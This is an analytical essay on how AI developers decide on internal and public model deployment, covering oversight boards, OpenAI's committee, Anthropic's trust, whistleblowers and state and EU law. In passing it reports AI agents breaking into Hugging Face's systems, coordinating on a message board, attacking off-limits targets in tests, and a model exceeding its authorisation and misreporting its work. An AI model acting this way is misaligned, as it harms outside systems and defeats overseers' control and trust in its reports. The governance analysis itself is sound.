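*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) paraphrases Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, as saying that the company keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. She was explaining why GPT-6.1 Astra would not come out in October. Her remark implies that a model can fall short of this bar and still be acceptable for internal use, though she did not describe the internal standard.

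There are good reasons to treat internal use differently from release. A company has relatively few employees, knows who they are, and can withdraw their access in minutes. Very few of them are likely to want help with a cyberattack. Researchers also have to run a flawed model to find out what is wrong with it. The long-running model had passed OpenAI's existing tests, and its worst behaviour appeared only when staff used it for real work. If OpenAI had required it to meet the standard for release first, the company might have taken longer to discover that behaviour. Measuring a dangerous ability can also require switching off the filters that would apply to customers.

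These reasons apply mainly to misuse by people. They are much weaker when the danger is a model acting against instructions, because an internal agent may have access to source code, other models and the computers that train them. OpenAI accepted in September that this second risk applies to internal development as well as to release.

The Hugging Face case suggests that the lower standard for internal use did harm. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for customers would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these reconstructions itself, with hindsight,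 but they suggest that the attack was easier to foresee than the company had an interest in showing.

In another test based on the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A developer could argue from such results that better-behaved models will make strict internal controls less necessary. But six days after Astra's release began, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

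It is therefore reasonable to let staff use a model that answers questions customers could not ask, but not to give that model weaker containment or less monitoring than a customer's copy would have. OpenAI estimates that full monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and decided after the attack that this was worthwhile. An agreement could allow exceptions for tests that need the safeguards off, as long as they run in stronger isolation.

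### Apollo's team and board

In 2025, more than a year before the attack, *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposed that developers create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions about internal deployment and enforce the company's safety framework. The natural division is for the team to do the daily work and the board to make the final decision. Apollo also wanted developers to test models for scheming before internal use and to limit each employee's access to what their work requires.

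The proposal fits the case of the long-running model well. The team would have collected the reports of misbehaviour, and the board would have decided whether the new safeguards justified restoring access. People whose job was oversight would then have made the decision. They would have had time to make it, because the pause was long enough for OpenAI to build new tests and retrain the model.

It fits the early stages of the Hugging Face incident less well. Nobody had asked to deploy the research prototype, which was still in training and testing, so a board that waited for requests might never have heard of it. The team would have been more useful. The employees who saw the message board in May would have had an obvious place to report it, and a team that already knew about it might have judged the alert of 27 June differently. For this to work, the team would need authority over training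 and test runs as well as finished models.

A board would also have been too slow to stop the attack. On 11 July the agents went from preparing their first successful technique to running commands on Hugging Face's machines in about 13 hours. Staff on call or an automatic system must be able to stop a run without waiting for a meeting. The board's natural role is to approve restarts. The clearest example is the tests that resumed on 7 July, because OpenAI had just discovered a serious break-in on its own server, and a week's delay would have done little harm compared with what followed. Even then, a board that was told about the server but not the message board could have approved the restart in good faith.

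OpenAI already has bodies like those Apollo proposes. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee have reviewed its response to the attack. But the chief executive can decide without the advisory group. Apollo's proposed board would change this only if he could not overrule it or replace its members at will.

None of this would give outsiders a say. Apollo's proposal comes closest, because it asks developers to write a system card before internal use begins and to share critical information with selected government agencies as well as cleared staff. California already requires some reporting on internal use. Under Apollo's proposal, officials could learn about Tern in February, when Larkfield's engineers started using it, but they would need a separate power to make Larkfield wait.

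## Whether boards, trusts and employees can reverse a deployment decision

A company's directors can legally overrule its managers. OpenAI has also added a committee of its nonprofit's board, and Anthropic a trust, each meant to put safety ahead of profit. An outsider with no right to stop a release may still get it delayed or withdrawn by persuading one of these bodies, or by persuading employees to press for a delay or withdrawal.

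### How to test an accountability body

To reverse a deployment decision, a body needs the formal power to do so, and its members need to hear about a problem in time and be able to act without losing their seats.

| What to establish | Strong position | Weak position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The company needs the body's approval to deploy | The body may only recommend |
| Information | Staff who test models report to it directly | The chief executive chooses what it sees |
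| Independence | Members have no job, shares or contracts at stake | Members run the company or do business with it |
| Removal | Members serve fixed terms that executives cannot cut short | The people under supervision can replace them |
| Use | It has delayed a named release and given reasons | There is no known case |

A right of approval is stronger than a power to order a halt. If a developer needs its safety committee's approval to release a model, the release must wait until the committee finishes its review, even if that takes longer than planned. A committee that can only order a halt must act before the planned release date, or the release goes ahead.

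If the last row of the table shows that a body has never stopped anything, the body may be weak, or the company may have brought it only models that were ready.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after several senior safety staff had left. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Six of its nine original members worked for OpenAI: the chief executive, Sam Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment and security.

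In September 2024, OpenAI's safety committee became an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman left the committee and that its powers grew. By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

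The committee's powers became part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, when the company reorganised in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter), controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Delaware's terms, announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), largely match those in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

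Under the California memorandum, the committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The nonprofit and the for-profit company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

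The memorandum's terms give the committee much more power than the earlier Preparedness Framework, which lets Altman release a model without waiting for the committee. Under the memorandum, the committee should be able to prevent the release.

The scope of the approval right is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that the company also has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" action. Letting Tern read customers' email might count, or Larkfield might call it an ordinary product change. Internal use is also uncertain. The committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", which is broad enough to include internal use, but its express power to halt refers only to release.

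#### What the committee hears

Kolter may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, and anything else they are given on safety and security. This access is useful, but it depends on what the directors have been told. In 2022 the directors apparently learned of the India test from an employee in a corridor, and an observer with Kolter's rights would have known no more than they did. The committee can ask for reports, but its members first have to know there is something to ask about.

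For the Hugging Face attack, it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time about the agents' message board or the restart of the cybersecurity tests.

Its members also work part-time. The memorandum obliges the company to supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone had been hired to help with oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the for-profit company "ensures safety". A few part-time directors can review a summary of test results before a release, but they would struggle to notice on their own if it had left something out.

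#### Who sits on it and who can remove them

In November 2025 the committee had four members, and all except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*). Those three had duties to both organisations. The attorneys general wanted more separation, so one of their conditions was that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the company's board (WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*).

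OpenAI appears to have met this condition in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee, while at the company he is only a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked for the US government's testing institute. He still advises the institute but will take no part in its model evaluations or in anything involving OpenAI.

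Christiano's published views make it hard to dismiss him as a compliant choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules, so it is unclear whether a single member could delay a deployment.

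The wider board is less independent. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten on the nonprofit's board before Christiano joined. Two of the six, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, and their companies are OpenAI customers. These directors have business interests in the company they supervise, but a customer would not necessarily favour a quick release, and banks have good reason to fear a model that can break into networks.

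The committee is probably most vulnerable to the removal of its members. A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, and Altman sits on the nonprofit's board. The California memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not give him a fixed term. It requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but not before a change in the committee's membership, although Delaware requires notice of significant changes in governance.

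#### Whether it has stopped a release

For a long time, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the committee had ever requested a delay. In the November 2025 interview, Kolter said it could request delays until certain safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

He testified at the Musk trial six months later that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its questions had delayed a model while staff gathered more data. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript.

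This sworn statement is the best evidence that any safety body at a major developer has delayed a release over its own concerns, and it describes a practice, not just a written rule. It omits which models were involved, when, how long the delays lasted and what changed as a result. The requests met no resistance, so they are little evidence of what would happen if Altman refused one. There is no documented case of the committee rejecting a model outright.

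The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra came after this testimony, so it cannot be one of the two delays. OpenAI's statements about the decision came from Saachi Jain and did not mention the committee. The committee may have been involved, but the evidence suggests that management made the decision.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust can choose directors, but it has no announced power to approve or stop a release. Under the design Anthropic published in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The number of directors they elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, until it reached a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Christiano was one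 of the first five and left in 2024 to work for the government.

The trust's early choices for the board included Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. They knew how to run a large technology company but weren't specialists in AI safety, so on a technical question they would depend on what Anthropic's staff told them.

Anthropic's trust is better suited to changing who runs the company over several years than to stopping a particular release. If the trustees heard in June that Anthropic planned to release a model in July, and they thought it was dangerous, they could speak to the chief executive and the directors. If that failed, they could replace the directors they are entitled to remove and hope that the new ones formed a majority to overrule the decision. Replacing directors within a month would be difficult, and the trustees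 would have to find people willing to join a board during a dispute.

The trustees also need to know what is planned, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave them a right to be told of deployment decisions. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first. In February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause, that rule gave the trustees a chance to object but no vote.

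Anthropic's directors have more freedom than OpenAI's to weigh safety against profit, because OpenAI's directors are supposed to leave stockholders' interests out of safety decisions altogether. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. A director could delay a release at great cost without breaching that duty, and could probably defend approving it too.

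Stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and a company might want one in case its trustees became incompetent or captured. But the trust is meant to restrain the company when investors want it to go ahead, and those same investors could vote to weaken the trust. Anthropic did not give the required percentages in its 2023 description, but it said they would rise as the trust gained power.

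If the Class T shares keep their rights after Anthropic's planned stock market listing, the sale of ordinary shares would not by itself reduce the number of directors the trust can elect. A supermajority might also be harder to assemble among thousands of investors than among a few large ones. However, directors would see the share price fall on the day they announced a delay, and big funds could press them to change the governance structure. Anyone assessing the trust after a listing would need to check the company's charter for the supermajority thresholds, the shares that count towards them, and any date on which the Class T rights end.

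OpenAI's planned stock market listing poses a similar problem. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after the listing.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have no comparable separate body with the job of stopping a release when profit and safety conflict. DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has an ordinary board and two founders who hold a majority of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to negotiate a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Microsoft also has an ordinary board, elected by its shareholders. Either board could stop a release.

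### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive on 17 November 2023, using the strongest power a board has. He was back within five days, although no court had overturned their decision and nobody had shown that they lacked the authority to make it.

Four of the six members of the nonprofit's board voted to remove Altman: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said publicly that they did so because Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*), but they gave no examples.

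Toner gave more of the directors' reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence before the dismissal, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

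OpenAI gives a different account of Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the decision for the new board, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary that attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its powers, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes Altman calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" at the trial.

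The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. The directors said they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, and directors in that position cannot judge whether a product is dangerous. They did not claim that a particular product was dangerous. OpenAI's summary does not really address their complaint about the chief executive.

The board lost because its opponents could badly damage OpenAI by leaving. Within three days, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Investors pressed for Altman's return. The crisis also put in doubt a planned sale of some employee shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Mira Murati, then interim chief executive, testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart"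 (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board in the settlement. D'Angelo stayed, and six months later he became a founding member of the Safety and Security Committee.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a deployment, because removing a popular founder threatened everyone's job and shares at once. A six-week delay to one model would threaten much less, and Kolter's two requests apparently went through without opposition. But a delay threatens more when the release is worth more, so a committee that blocked a flagship model just before a stock market listing might face opposition from the same alliance of staff, investors and partners.

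The directors also weakened their position by refusing to explain their decision. Murati had her own complaints about Altman, but she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and did not get one that satisfied her. A committee that wants a delay to hold should have its evidence in writing and decide beforehand how much it can tell employees. The Safety and Security Committee's confidentiality could make it harder for that committee to justify a delay to employees.

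### Employees

Employees often see a problem before any director does, and a developer cannot build or run its models without them. This gives them great power when they act together, but they do not always use it in favour of caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used a joint letter to help restore a chief executive whom the board had dismissed for a lack of candour.

Employees have also contributed to holding a model back. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had voiced, according to Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Jain said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model had exceeded its authorisation and had fallen short in telling users what work it had done. The researchers and their managers agreed in this case, but if the managers had disagreed, the researchers would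 have needed someone else to take their concerns to.

Employees are unlikely to reverse a chief executive's decision if they can raise concerns only with the chief executive's subordinates. In 2024 the Office of Senator Schatz wrote to OpenAI, asking it to describe its whistleblower channels and say who they reported to. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised the same issue that June in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline and the Safety and Security Committee. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still a member of that committee at the time.

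Employees' clearest gain was in their own freedom to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Vox reported on the terms, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from most of these promises. Ordinary duties of confidentiality remained, so a former engineer who publicly called a release reckless still could not publish internal test results to support the claim.

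Resignations have a weaker record. Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company should have put far more of its effort into security, monitoring and safety. OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the previous summer. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks (CIO Dive). The day he joined, OpenAI, which had already dissolved his team, announced the Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2024). His departure may have hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4o, which it had released the week he resigned.

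In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He got a great deal of attention, but no developer is known to have changed a release because of him. A resignation also removes a sceptic from the meetings where the company will make its next decision, and the company can replace them with someone less likely to object.

Staff who take their concerns outside the company while still employed risk dismissal. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating their contacts with an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff had asked to inspect their phones and found that some of them had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on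 sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The three said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

The dismissed employees had been warning colleagues about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that developers should keep models monitorable, so the warning may have had some effect inside the company. The published accounts do not establish whether the dismissals were justified. A company is entitled to protect its designs, but an employee who thinks a design is dangerous may be unable to explain why without describing it. Whatever OpenAI intended, other employees have learned that they can be fired for an informal conversation with an outside expert, though the law may protect some reports to regulators.

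Apollo's embedded assessors may not talk to staff whom OpenAI has not approved, even when the employee approaches them first, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Unapproved employees therefore could not use the assessors as a safer route for confidential warnings about a manager's decision.

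## What courts and regulators can do after a promise is broken

An employee whose concern goes unanswered inside a developer may be able to take it to a regulator. The regulator's powers depend largely on whether the developer has broken a contract, a public pledge or a statutory duty. Courts and regulators also act more slowly than developers release models, so most remedies come after people have started using the model.

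### Who can enforce each kind of promise

Usually only the parties to a contract can sue over a breach. Suppose a developer, Larkfield, agreed to wait 30 days before releasing its model Tern if the nonprofit testing it objected, but released it after ten. A hospital that suffered an attack planned with Tern could not sue on that agreement unless the parties had intended it to benefit hospitals. The nonprofit could sue, but a court would normally compensate it only for its own loss, and it would lose almost nothing from the early release. To have the model withdrawn, it would need an injunction (a court order) and would have to persuade a judge within days. Many safety agreements state no remedy, so these general rules apply.

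A government that signs an agreement is better placed to enforce it. California is a party to the memorandum that sets out the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the memorandum's terms as "concessions" that his office secured. His office also supervises charities, so if OpenAI ignored the committee, the state could rely on charity law as well as the memorandum.

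A public pledge has no other party, so anyone who wants to enforce it needs something other than contract law. They might instead use the law against deceiving consumers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Larkfield would be at risk if it advertised that outsiders test every model and then sold one that no outsider had tested. But if it made the pledge sincerely and publicly dropped it a year later, it probably deceived nobody. Anthropic's open removal of its promise to pause would be hard to challenge as deceptive for the same reason.

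Investors can sue over false statements that affected the price of their shares. They usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. But a company can be liable without proof of intent for a material error in the document in which it first offers shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares, so a safety claim in their offering documents will carry more legal risk than the same claim in a blog post.

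Courts tend to discount vague ideals, however. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics had misled investors, because it considered the code aspirational. Courts would probably treat "Safety is central to our mission" the same way, but "A board committee approves every release" is a factual claim that an investor could prove false.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | Usual remedy | Main difficulty |
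|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an evaluator or partner | The parties | Compensation, sometimes an injunction | The evaluator has little loss of its own |
| Memorandum with a state | The state | A court order, depending on the terms | Officials may prefer to negotiate |
| Public pledge, as a claim to customers | The FTC and state attorneys general | Orders, refunds or penalties | A change of mind is not a deception |
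| Public pledge, as a claim to investors | Shareholders and the securities regulator | Compensation or penalties | Courts may call the pledge aspirational |
| Statutory duty | The regulator that the statute names | Fines, and sometimes orders | The statute may require only disclosure |

### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they judge their safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53*).

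The statute also requires the developer to publish a report before or when it makes a new model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Larkfield would therefore not have to publish a report when the nonprofit got Tern in April, but it would have to publish one by the time forty banks and hospitals got it in June.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Officials could therefore learn that Tern was already helping to design its successor without the public finding out.

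Under California law, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a prohibited misleading statement, or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). The law does not expressly give anyone the power to approve or stop a release. In the opening findings of California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers wrote that they wanted more transparency but that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

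SB 53 requires developers to report only some incidents of lost control or deception. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it subverts the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens during a test designed to elicit it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it probably depends on the rule about deception. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

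SB 53 also protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. A developer may not stop them from disclosing a danger to public health or safety, or a violation of the Act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists (ZwillGen). The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not informal conversations with outside researchers like those that preceded OpenAI's three dismissals. An employee who faces retaliation can sue under the Act, but only for an injunction and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

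Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their directors every quarter. This helps directors who would otherwise hear only what the chief executive tells them, but many developers release a model less than three months after getting its test results, so a report may reach directors after the release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

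The law firm Davis Polk says the amendments bring New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. The Act very likely covers internal use in a similar way. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, and the attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The final text has no whistleblower protection or audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

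Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Large developers must give the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks of internal use, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act also protects whistleblowers and requires confidential reporting channels.

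Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit. Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the framework duty also begins only in 2028.

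Like Anthropic's outside review, the audit checks only whether the developer followed its framework. It should still catch skipped steps, which outsiders have mostly learned about from leaks and lawsuits. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties match New York's (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

As a side effect, all three laws give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. OpenAI's second framework does not name its approver and has no rule on halting development. These omissions are consistent with that incentive, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for them.

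### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator more power over a release than any of the state laws. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is close to an enforceable right to stop a release, although it applies only to the European market.

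The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, before a model goes on the market, a report on the model's risks. The public may see only summaries. A developer that leaves the Code still has to comply with the Act, so it gains much less than it would by leaving the Seoul pledge.

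The Commission does not approve models in advance. Larkfield could submit its report on Tern in June and release the model in July, unless officials had found a problem by then. They can demand documents and, in some cases, test a model themselves, but the Act encourages them to talk to the developer first.

It is unclear how far the Act covers internal use. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals also exempts purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* examines the arguments for and against covering internal use. Under the Code, signatories should consider risks throughout a model's life, so Larkfield's report would probably cover Tern's months inside the company. The Act might not cover a prototype that the developer never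 meant to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers took effect in August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer yet. Its first step would probably be to request information, and it can fine a developer that gives a misleading answer.

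| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published or reported | Framework, report at release, incidents | Framework, report at release, incidents | The same, plus a yearly audit | Framework and model report to the AI Office; serious incidents |
| Internal use | Yes, including confidential summaries | Very likely, on California's model | Yes, including regular summaries | Partly; doubtful for models never released |
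| Power to stop a release | None stated | None stated | None stated | Yes, by a request backed by fines |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes | Yes, under a separate directive |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

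### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

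Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. The model's release relied on this narrower reading, which OpenAI had explained in the safety report it published with the model.

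A court might accept that reading, since OpenAI wrote the rule and may well have meant it that way. But if a developer can wait until release day to clarify an unclear rule, the law gives outsiders little protection before then. The California attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the allegation. By May, OpenAI had moved its Californian duties into its second framework, so a similar complaint about a newer model would probably have to be based on that document.

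### The FTC inquiry

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency is investigating unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. It later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also planned to seek testimony from their top executives, according to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

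The FTC's request for both marketing materials and incident records suggests a deception case, in which officials compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found a violation (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that such investigations can lead to civil penalties. For ordinary deception, a company usually faces these penalties only if it has broken an earlier order. Facebook paid $5 billion on that basis in 2019. The most useful result for deployment decisions might therefore be a settlement in which a developer accepts an order about testing or monitoring, because the next breach would be much more expensive.

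### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

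The complaint's caption cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Under the older laws, a court can order a company to change how it works, which SB 53's penalty clause does not allow. The state has asked for such an order, and for OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue. The order could be the first to restrict a developer's internal use of its models, because the case is mainly about training and testing.

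The state also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If 200,000 Californian customers had each received a misleading assurance and the court treated each assurance as a violation, each defendant would owe $500 million.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These reports do not mean that OpenAI carried out 80 attacks. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is right, the attorney general still lacked much of the information he needed, despite SB 53's reporting duties.

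OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other developers' models have broken into outside systems, but neither that nor the reports would excuse misleading assurances given before the attack, if the state can prove them.

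No court has ruled on the claims, and a ruling could take years. For example, a California nuisance case against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019. A judge can order temporary measures much sooner, but only if the state shows that it cannot safely wait for a trial.

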